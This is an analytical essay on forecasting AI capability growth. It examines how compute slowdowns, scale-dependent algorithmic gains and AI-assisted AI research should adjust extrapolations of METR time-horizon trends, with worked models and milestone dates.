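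The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 budget. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs, and nobody knows how many developers followed the older advice on dividing compute.

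Ho's 2024 paper looked for changing exponents in historical data and found the changes negligible. This is weaker evidence against Gundlach and colleagues than it seems, because their exponents differ by only 0.026. A difference that small is hard to detect in scattered data from different developers, but it has a large effect over many powers of ten.

### When compute and efficiency are not separate

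The accounting identity treats training compute and algorithmic efficiency as separate drivers. Suppose instead that efficiency is N × T^s, where T is training compute, N covers gains that are the same at every scale, and s measures how strongly the other gains depend on scale. Then:

effective compute = T × N × T^s = N × T^(1+s)

A change in compute growth now has 1 + s times the effect. Suppose, as before, that compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, and that compute growth then falls to twofold a year.

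| Share of efficiency gains that depend on scale | Growth of effective compute after the slowdown | Fall in its logarithmic growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0× a year | 28% |
| 50% | 4.6× a year | 39% |
| 88% | 3.7× a year | 47% |

In the last row, a measure of ability that had doubled every seven months would take 13 months to double, not the 9.7 months calculated earlier without scale dependence.

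The last row is probably too pessimistic for a forecast made today, because the 88% compares recent models with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of reference model matters by measuring the same series of mixture-of-experts Transformers against two of them. The series' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM as compute rises, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the series is always twice as efficient.

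A scaling slope measured on Transformers already includes their stronger response to compute. A forecaster who takes compute's effect from such a slope and then adds a penalty for the 88% counts the Transformer's advantage twice. An extra penalty is justified only if later methods have made the slope steeper still. The three Llama generations have slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which show no such steepening, but this is weak evidence because each generation has only four models. Newer mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, may also work better at larger scale.

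How a compute slowdown affects capability also depends on why past methods favoured scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is compute and A is the quality of the available algorithms. If compute stops growing, capability cannot exceed T², however good the algorithms become. But developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to do large runs. If compute became scarce, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university laboratories already do, and the penalty would then shrink over time.

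Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats these scale-dependent gains as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress. That seems right if compute keeps growing, since the gains would continue too. They matter much more if the forecaster expects compute growth to slow.

### Researchers or experimental compute

Even efficiency gains that do not depend on the size of the final training run require inputs. Forecasters disagree about whether the main input is researchers or the compute they use for experiments. Past growth rates cannot settle this because both inputs have grown at similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year.

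Companies' spending is one source of evidence. If a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research output rises when that input grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up around a third of the cost of developing models. If compute for experiments were the other two-thirds, doubling only the staff would raise research output by about 26%, and doubling only the compute would raise it by 59%. These shares reflect what companies believe about their research, and they apply only to modest changes. They do not show how far extra staff could make up for a severe shortage of compute, a question on which Whitfill and Wu's two models gave opposite results.

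Researchers at the leading companies give another reason to emphasise compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a company short of compute would struggle to identify its best ideas, even if it had many good ones.

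However, Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's steeper slope in three days on eight chips that were several generations old. A series of small runs can therefore reveal some improvements that matter at scale. But the team knew in advance which design would win, unlike a researcher choosing among hundreds of candidates.

DeepSeek quickly caught up with OpenAI's o1 using less training compute, which suggests that skilled researchers can do a lot with modest resources. It is weaker evidence that they can make new discoveries that way, because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek may have learned from the outputs of other models.

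The year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute counts against the view that efficiency gains come mainly from larger training runs. It does not favour either side, though, because companies were still adding both staff and compute for experiments. They were also spending heavily on data, which fits neither category well. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

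Suppose efficiency grows in step with research effort, and the logarithmic growth rate of experimental compute halves, from threefold to 1.7-fold a year, while hiring continues as before. Efficiency would keep growing threefold a year if only researchers mattered, but it would grow 1.7-fold if only compute mattered and about 2.1-fold if both were weighted by the spending shares above. Companies could narrow this range without the expensive experiments Ho and Whitfill proposed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

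### How firmly efficiency can be forecast

Published growth rates for training compute mostly lie between four- and fivefold a year, or 1.4 to 1.6 in natural logarithms. Epoch AI's 80% interval for efficiency growth is two- to 50-fold, or 0.7 to 3.9. In logarithms, the highest efficiency rate is more than five times the lowest, while the highest compute rate is about 16% above the lowest.

This uncertainty matters once compute growth slows. Suppose compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and its logarithmic growth rate halves. The growth rate of effective compute then falls by 34% if efficiency keeps improving twofold a year, but by only 14% if it keeps improving 50-fold a year.

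A forecaster may suspect that gains from data filtering are running out, or that another advance like reasoning is close, but neither suspicion justifies a correction unless the forecaster can usefully estimate when the change will come and how large it will be. A reasonable default is to assume that efficiency keeps improving at its past rate while its inputs keep growing, and that it improves somewhat more slowly when compute growth slows. That slowdown could reasonably range from none to fully proportional to the slowdown in compute, and current evidence does not identify a precise point in that range.

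## Lowering a forecast for a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues assume the far end of that range. In their November 2025 model, algorithmic progress slows in full proportion to compute, so a forecaster can convert a compute forecast directly into a time horizon forecast. They wrote out every step, which makes it easy to see what such a correction has to assume.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

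The model starts by treating the 50% time horizon, Y, as a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. F can be any smooth function, but the equation already assumes that doubling A helps exactly as much as doubling C. It also leaves out the compute a model uses while working on a task. Written in growth rates (logarithmic ones, here and below), it becomes:

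growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation describes how research produces better algorithms, and comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on growth:

growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant. A higher λ means that extra experiments speed up research more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate where the top and bottom of the fraction rise equally fast:

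growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Most of the correction depends on this equation, because it makes algorithmic progress slow whenever growth in experimental compute slows. It has no term for researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips.

The rate also takes time to settle. Half of any gap between the current rate and the settled rate closes in ln 2 / (λ × growth of E) years. If λ is 1, that is six months when experimental compute grows fourfold a year and a year when it grows twofold. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this lag and the months between obtaining chips and releasing a model, so their forecasts have a slowdown affecting the horizon somewhat too early.

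They next assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research and development compute, R. Both then grow at the same rate as R:

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

The last step relies on the roughly constant growth rates of the horizon and compute between 2019 and 2025. If λ/β was constant, ε must have been constant too, which makes F a power law over that period. If F remains a power law, the coefficient on the growth of R is a single constant, and the forecaster can calculate it by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth, without knowing ε or λ/β separately. The constant also includes the effect of anything else that raised horizons in those years, such as better data.

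For OpenAI, compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the constant is close to one. The model then implies that the horizon doubles each time OpenAI's research compute doubles.

### The test on two model families

If F is a power law, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute among models that share the same algorithms, with the same slope in every model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

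This gave them 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude in compute. They fitted a single slope to all the data, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell somewhat below the line.

Part of that flattening may have arisen because Meta trained every model size on the same text. The smallest Llama, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter, and the largest, with 405 billion, on about 38. The corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that the smallest model could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of its compute, while the largest used its compute almost optimally. Raw compute therefore overstates how much compute the small models needed to reach their loss. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced it with the least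 compute that would have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949, but some flattening remained.

The result supports a roughly constant ε, but not this model in particular. The test varies training compute while holding algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence about the equation for how ideas are produced.

The size of the correction depends on whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. From their slope, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 37. If it kept growing 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow horizon growth by about a quarter instead of a half. The 30 points would be the same in either case.

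A power law also requires each doubling of the horizon to take the same multiple of effective compute. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, so this was probably false for part of the period that Whitfill and colleagues used. This problem matters less for forecasts that start at many hours, where the fitted relation is close to a straight line.

### Why later milestones slip further

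Whitfill and colleagues forecast compute from OpenAI's own spending projection to 2030, which Efrati and Muppidi reported in *OpenAI's $350 Billion Computing Cost Problem*. They assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. In this forecast, compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

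Their delays grow quickly with the difficulty of the milestone.

| Milestone | Version of the model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week at 50% | Main | 2 years |
| One month at 50% | Main | 4 years (2029 to 2033) |
| One month at 80% | Main | 7 years |
| One week at 50% | Falling returns | 7 years |

The reason is that the slowdown stretches only the part of the path that comes after it. If the baseline reaches a milestone m years after the slowdown begins, and growth has fallen to a share r of its old rate, then:

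delay = m × (1/r − 1)

If r is 30%, a milestone due one year after the slowdown begins arrives 2.3 years late, and one due after three years arrives seven years late. An 80% horizon of one month takes longer to reach than a 50% horizon of one month, so more of the growth required to reach it falls in the slow period.

The version with falling returns lets ε shrink as compute grows, so each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller factor than the last. R² rises to 0.972, but this is weak evidence for falling returns because the more flexible curve includes the constant slope as a special case and can't fit worse. Allowing returns to fall adds five years to the delay of the one-week milestone, and Whitfill and colleagues conclude that their main delay estimates are too short if returns fall at all. Horizons have since grown faster than the old trend, whereas falling returns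 alone would have slowed that growth.

The version with research labour makes the delay shorter. It replaces experimental compute with a weighted mix of compute and researchers, L:

growth of A = (λ/β) × (0.33 × growth of E + 0.67 × growth of L)

The weights and a value of 0.95 for λ/β are Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI. Because OpenAI's staff grew slowly, the correction hardly changes as long as all researchers are human. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the horizon on trend. No company can hire that fast, but AI systems might supply the labour.

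This result depends heavily on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues' spending shares imply a weight of about one-third for researchers, half of Ho and Whitfill's figure. With that weight, labour would have to grow 57-fold a year to compensate.

### The one-month milestone from today's starting point

The baseline has changed substantially since November 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 findings that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's 167-hour month is only 2.1 doublings above a 40-hour week.

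OpenAI's plans have changed as well. In February 2026 the company projected spending $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER* quotes figures for the later years: $121 billion in 2028, slightly more in 2029, and less than $100 billion in 2030. (The quotation has "million" for 2030, but only billions fit the total.)

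If operations per dollar improve by 32% a year, research compute grows about 2.7-fold from 2026 to 2027, 2.5-fold the next year and 1.35-fold the year after. The old rate was about 3.3-fold a year, assuming OpenAI's compute grew as fast as a horizon that doubled every seven months. On a log scale, growth is about 80% of the old rate until mid-2028 and then about a quarter of it.

Applying the 80% to three baselines, all starting from 40 hours on 20 November 2026, gives these dates for a 50% horizon of one month:

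| Doubling time | Baseline | With the compute correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | end of August 2027 | 2 months |
| 131 days | August 2027 | October 2027 | 2 months |
| 7 months | February 2028 | May 2028 | 4 months |

Little of the original four-year delay remains because every date in the table comes before the sharp slowdown. The remaining delay depends on which past growth rate the forecaster uses. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute was about $9 billion for 2025, so $32 billion in 2026 would be an unusually large jump. Compared with that jump, growth in 2027 looks like a sharper slowdown, and the delay on the fastest baseline rises to nearly five months.

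More recent plans point towards a shorter delay. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation in which OpenAI plans to spend 43% more on computing power and infrastructure through 2030 than the target it gave investors in February. The two figures may cover different things, and the reports don't break the new total down by year.

The correction still matters for harder milestones. A 50% horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is 5.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, the baseline reaches it in July 2028. If compute follows the February projection and then keeps growing at a quarter of the old rate, the forecast date moves to about February 2030, 18 months later. The fall in spending projected for 2030 would delay it further.

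If the one-month milestone arrives in 2027 or early 2028, the original baseline of 2029 will have been one to two years late and the corrected forecast of 2033 five to six years late. Even if OpenAI's compute slows exactly as the company projected, the correction will have made the forecast much worse, because it moved a date that was already too late even later.

### How well the correction meets the conditions

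For the one-month milestone, the correction fails two of the six conditions, regardless of whether the model is sound. First, compute stays close to its previous trend until the milestone is reached. Second, a two-month delay is only about half a doubling at the current pace, well within METR's measurement error. Leaving out the correction therefore makes the forecast almost no less accurate.

The one-year milestone is a better candidate for correction, and the case for correcting it depends on how much forecasters know about compute's effect and its future growth. The two model families provide some evidence about the effect of training compute, though it is limited. There is no comparable evidence for experimental compute, which accounts for about half of the slowdown in the model.

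Future compute seems easier to predict than capability. Even a 43% revision to OpenAI's total is only half a doubling of compute, which the model converts into about half a doubling of the horizon. The date of the slowdown is harder to predict. The Decoder lists three projections of OpenAI's cash flow, made between early 2025 and early 2026. The expected cash burn for 2028 rose from $11 billion to $47 billion and then $85 billion, and the forecast for 2029 changed from a $12 billion surplus to a $51 billion loss. All three projections still show a surplus of about $40 billion in 2030.

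A company raising money has a reason to show investors a plan that ends in profit, and it can do that partly by projecting slower growth in training costs. The projected slowdown may therefore reflect what investors want to see more than when compute growth will actually slow. The slowdown could also come earlier than planned. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* says that OpenAI is on course to use up by 2028 the $122 billion it raised in March. Delays in building data centres and chip factories are independent evidence for a slowdown, but they don't show when it will happen either.

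Other drivers of progress or other companies may also make up for scarce compute. The forecast applies OpenAI's spending to a measure of the best model from any developer, so if OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic kept expanding, the frontier horizon could stay closer to its trend than the correction implies.

The baseline could also include a temporary burst of compute, which would make the correction too small. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview's abilities might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. A forecaster who extended a trend steepened by such a burst would need to lower the forecast even if compute growth only returned to normal.

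### Faster horizons without faster compute growth

The model's central claim is that horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth. If the horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, growth in research compute should have risen from 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew only about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI, accounting for better chips, estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. OpenAI's research compute probably grew more slowly than that in 2025, because serving users took a rising share.

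Anthropic's recent acceleration is harder for the model to explain, because METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The model also includes experimental compute, which could in principle have caused the acceleration. But if training compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, experimental compute would have had to grow about 30-fold a year to make capability grow 1.9 times as fast (with λ/β at 0.95). That is far above any published estimate of a leading developer's compute growth.

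The year when frontier training compute hardly grew is also hard to explain. An appendix to the paper lets the shares of compute going to training and experiments vary. If training takes a tenth of research compute and stays flat while the total grows 3.3-fold, horizon growth should fall by nearly half. Epoch AI instead found that horizon growth sped up when reasoning models arrived. The assumption of a constant trend was already doubtful when Whitfill and colleagues published, since METR's estimates at the time showed faster doubling from 2024.

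At least one assumption must therefore be wrong, and the size of the correction depends on which one. Reinforcement learning may have increased ε, so that the same growth in compute now lengthens the horizon more. If so, the old proportionality constant is too low, but a forecaster can estimate a new one from recent data, and halving compute growth would still halve horizon growth.

Alternatively, something other than compute may have added to algorithmic progress, such as better training tasks or AI systems doing research. Suppose compute still produces the old rate of growth and the other cause adds 90% of that rate. Halving compute growth then lowers the total from 1.9 times the old rate to 1.4 times, a fall of 26%. If the other cause was a one-off gain from reasoning models, its contribution will fade whatever happens to compute, and the forecaster should lower the baseline for that too.

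These explanations lead to different forecasts for the one-year milestone. If all horizon growth depends on compute, the milestone arrives 18 months later under OpenAI's February projection. If only 1/1.9 of the growth depends on compute and the rest continues, the delay is about four months.

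## Raising a forecast because AI does AI research

A forecaster who lowers a trend because compute is scarce assumes that nothing else will make up for the shortage. AI might do so by speeding up AI research. AI systems already write code and run experiments at the companies that build them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) reports that some observers expect this to lead to fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

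### When the feedback sustains itself

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and have just taken 12 months to double algorithmic efficiency. Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes the AI 1.6 times as fast at research, the next doubling takes 12 × 1.4/1.6, or 10.5 months. The following two take 9.2 and 8.0 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling makes the AI only 1.2 times as fast, the next three take 14, 16 and 19 months, and progress keeps slowing.

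The general condition comes from adding labour to the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for research. Let L be research labour, human or artificial, and w its weight relative to experimental compute, E:

growth of A = k × (E^(1−w) × L^w)^λ / A^β

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Human labour grows only as fast as companies can hire, but AI labour grows with A, because better methods let the same chips run more copies of a model or make each copy more useful. If L is proportional to A^s and the number of chips is fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(s × w × λ − β). Progress therefore accelerates without new chips if:

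s × w × λ > β

The same AI can fall below this threshold if experiments are scarce. An AI that would make research 1.6 times as fast if only labour mattered makes it 1.2 times as fast if labour has a weight of 39%. Even the lower figure assumes that labour can always replace some compute. If labour can hardly replace compute, as one of Whitfill and Wu's models suggests, extra AI researchers soon add almost nothing.

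With Ho and Whitfill's estimates for OpenAI (0.95 for λ/β and 0.67 for w), the condition holds if s is above 1.6. If w is instead one-third, as Cunningham and colleagues' spending shares imply, s has to be above 3.2. If a doubling of efficiency only doubled the number of copies, s would be 1 and the feedback would fade in both cases. No one knows how much the greater ability of each copy adds to s.

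Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster while the supply of chips is growing. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, human staff grow 1.6-fold, λ/β is 0.95 and s is 1. If labour has a weight of one-third in research input, efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year as long as humans do the research. If AI did all of it, research labour would grow with both compute and efficiency, and efficiency growth would settle at 6.9-fold a year. The logarithm of effective compute would then grow 1.4 times as fast as it does with human researchers. With a weight of two-thirds on labour, it would grow 2.4 times as fast.

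The threshold matters less over short periods than over long ones. In the opening example, there are 2.5 doublings in two years in the accelerating case and 1.6 in the fading case, compared with two at a steady pace. In the accelerating case, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within seven years, so some limit that it leaves out must eventually stop the acceleration. A forecaster looking two years ahead mainly needs to know how much AI speeds up research now and how quickly that is changing.

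Better AI also brings in money that developers can spend on chips. Todd finds that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annualised rate in early 2026. Compute forecasts based on the companies' spending plans already include this effect.

### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence of the feedback's current strength is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use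 of its models.

The headline figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, and METR tried other ways of calculating it.

| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |

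METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The time horizon trend follows the best model from any developer, so 1.4 is the more relevant figure for correcting the trend.

The estimate also depends on unreleased models. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's is higher because it included new unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October. thezvi says that with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace.

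METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* describes as the researchers' subjective estimate. The published part of the reasoning is largely a process of elimination. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening, METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because returns to research diminish and progress depends on compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast. METR then found that growth in training compute had not sped up, while Anthropic's use of AI had grown enormously. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace.

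Elimination works only if the list of causes is complete, and hiring is another possible cause. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026, whereas the factor of 1.9 covers the whole year before it. If we apply the 80% to that year's additional growth, AI accounts for about 0.7 times the old rate (80% of 0.9), which is probably too high as an average for the year.

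According to Xataka, the evidence that Anthropic redacted includes estimates of how much training had accelerated, the division of progress between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. A forecaster would need these figures to decide how large a correction to make. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who said the company withheld the details because they were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

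The true acceleration could be smaller than METR's estimate if Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually slow, if causes other than AI mattered more, or if the index overstates progress because its tasks are easy to check. It could be larger if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates the models' effects on real work. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed internally about how to read the evidence. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

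Still, the finding is not easy to dismiss. METR's staff had expected no substantial acceleration, and thezvi notes that Greenblatt had predicted an AI speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) goes further and calls it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

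### How much more productive are the researchers?

Employees' estimates of AI's effect are much higher. In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

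An earlier survey put the median productivity multiplier at four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI if its technical staff did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) also found an Anthropic staff survey to be poor evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

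One reason for inflated answers is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. If AI builds a dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week, the time saved is large but the dashboard may be worth little. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The workers reported a median speed gain of 3x but a value gain of only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far off such estimates had been before.

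METR had learned this from an experiment in early 2025, in which it randomly decided whether experienced programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (interval from 2% to 39% longer). Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks then took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first study (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

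Both results probably understate the gain, because the randomised experiment lost the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have kept more people away. The participants were also open-source programmers, not researchers at a company with unreleased models.

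Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's code. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps with nothing else, and research output depends on code and other work with equal weights. Output then rises by:

8^0.5 = 2.83

How well code can replace other work hardly affects this result. If the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers will shift time to their other work and spend only 17% of their time on code. To produce eight times as much code, they must then be coding 23 times as fast, and total output rises 2.75-fold. If the two are good substitutes (an elasticity of 2), researchers will spend 83% of their time on code, so they must be coding only 4.8 times as fast to produce the same amount, and total output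 rises 2.91-fold. Kwa gets a 2.3- to 2.7-fold rise if AI mostly speeds up less important code.

The more vulnerable assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of the eightfold figure, says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very imprecise. Correcting for the extra lines lowers Kwa's range to 1.8–2.1. Researchers may also produce a lot of code that is barely useful. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

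When researchers become more productive, research speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments still need compute. Kwa cites Greenblatt's suggestion that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Multiplying labour by 2.83 with compute unchanged would then make research 1.77 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI's effect on its overall pace was well short of a doubling.

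Capability growth speeds up even less if AI improves only algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency accounts for 44% of the growth of effective compute, as in the earlier accounting example, then efficiency growing 1.77 times as fast makes effective compute grow only 1.34 times as fast.

The calculation can also be run backwards from METR's assessment. For AI to add 0.72 of the old growth rate, efficiency would have to improve 2.6 times as fast, which requires researchers to be about 5.8 times as productive. That is twice Kwa's figure and half the staff's. If AI also caused 80% of the acceleration across all developers, researchers would need to be only 2.7 times as productive. This is close to Kwa's figure, though partly by luck, since the weights are rough and his figure describes an earlier quarter. But the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers is much easier to reconcile with the other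 evidence than the 1.9-fold acceleration.

### From feedback to dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built the best-known model that forecasts dates from the feedback between AI progress and AI research. Its December 2025 version runs in small time steps. At each step, it uses human and AI coding labour and compute to calculate how many experiments a company can run. It multiplies this by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running, to get research effort. Research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, but the same effort yields smaller gains as ideas get harder to find. The model multiplies this efficiency by training compute to get effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the coding and eventually gains better research taste, and these improvements carry into the next step.

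The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute would automate coding completely. This estimate comes largely from extending METR's time horizon to a chosen length. Running the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities then produces a spread of dates.

The group's earlier model, published in April 2025 with its scenario *AI 2027*, relied more openly on the shape of a curve. In one version that received considerable weight, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous blogger titotal attacked this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the next doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date.

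One of titotal's objections was that AI's current ability barely affects such a forecast. On this curve, going from a horizon of one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 31 months. Starting from one second, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, adds only ten months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would add 53. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Titotal also argued that the model fitted past horizons badly when run backwards, and that the general case for acceleration did not support this particular curve.

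The general case for faster-than-exponential growth has some merit. An AI that could match people on tasks of any length would by definition have an infinite horizon, which a constant doubling time never reaches. Going from one-year to two-year tasks may also require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. In his reply to titotal, Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, corrected several errors but still defended faster-than-exponential growth on similar grounds. These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they don't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 2% less. At 2%, the horizon would take 225 months to become infinite.

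The group has since made large revisions in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years later than the previous model had, mainly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In April 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. The model's central dates thus depend heavily on both an uncertain estimate of how much AI speeds up research and the latest slope of the baseline trend.

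### Counting the same speed-up twice

A forecaster who puts a recent slope into a model with feedback can count AI's help twice, the mistake described earlier. Kokotajlo's four months is a sound starting point if it represents today's pace, including AI's help, and the model adds only later changes in that help.

Suppose a time horizon doubled every seven months until October 2025, has grown 1.9 times as fast since then, and will continue at this faster pace. In November 2026 the horizon is 40 hours, and it will take another 21 months to reach 2,000 hours. The table shows the forecasts people would make if they drew a line through the first and last points of different periods and then multiplied its slope by 1.9.

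| Data used for the baseline | Baseline forecast | Factor that should be added | Forecast after adding 1.9× anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2025 | 40 months | 1.9× | 21 months |
| January 2024 to November 2026 | 30 months | 1.4× | 16 months |
| October 2025 to November 2026 | 21 months | none | 11 months |

The forecaster with the newest data makes the largest mistake and predicts the milestone in about half the time it should take.

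The real trend is less tidy. Epoch AI found that growth in horizons had already sped up when reasoning models arrived. The doubling time was about 3.6 months in early 2026 and in November. If AI research had sped up the frontier by a further 1.9 times in between, the doubling time should have fallen towards two months.

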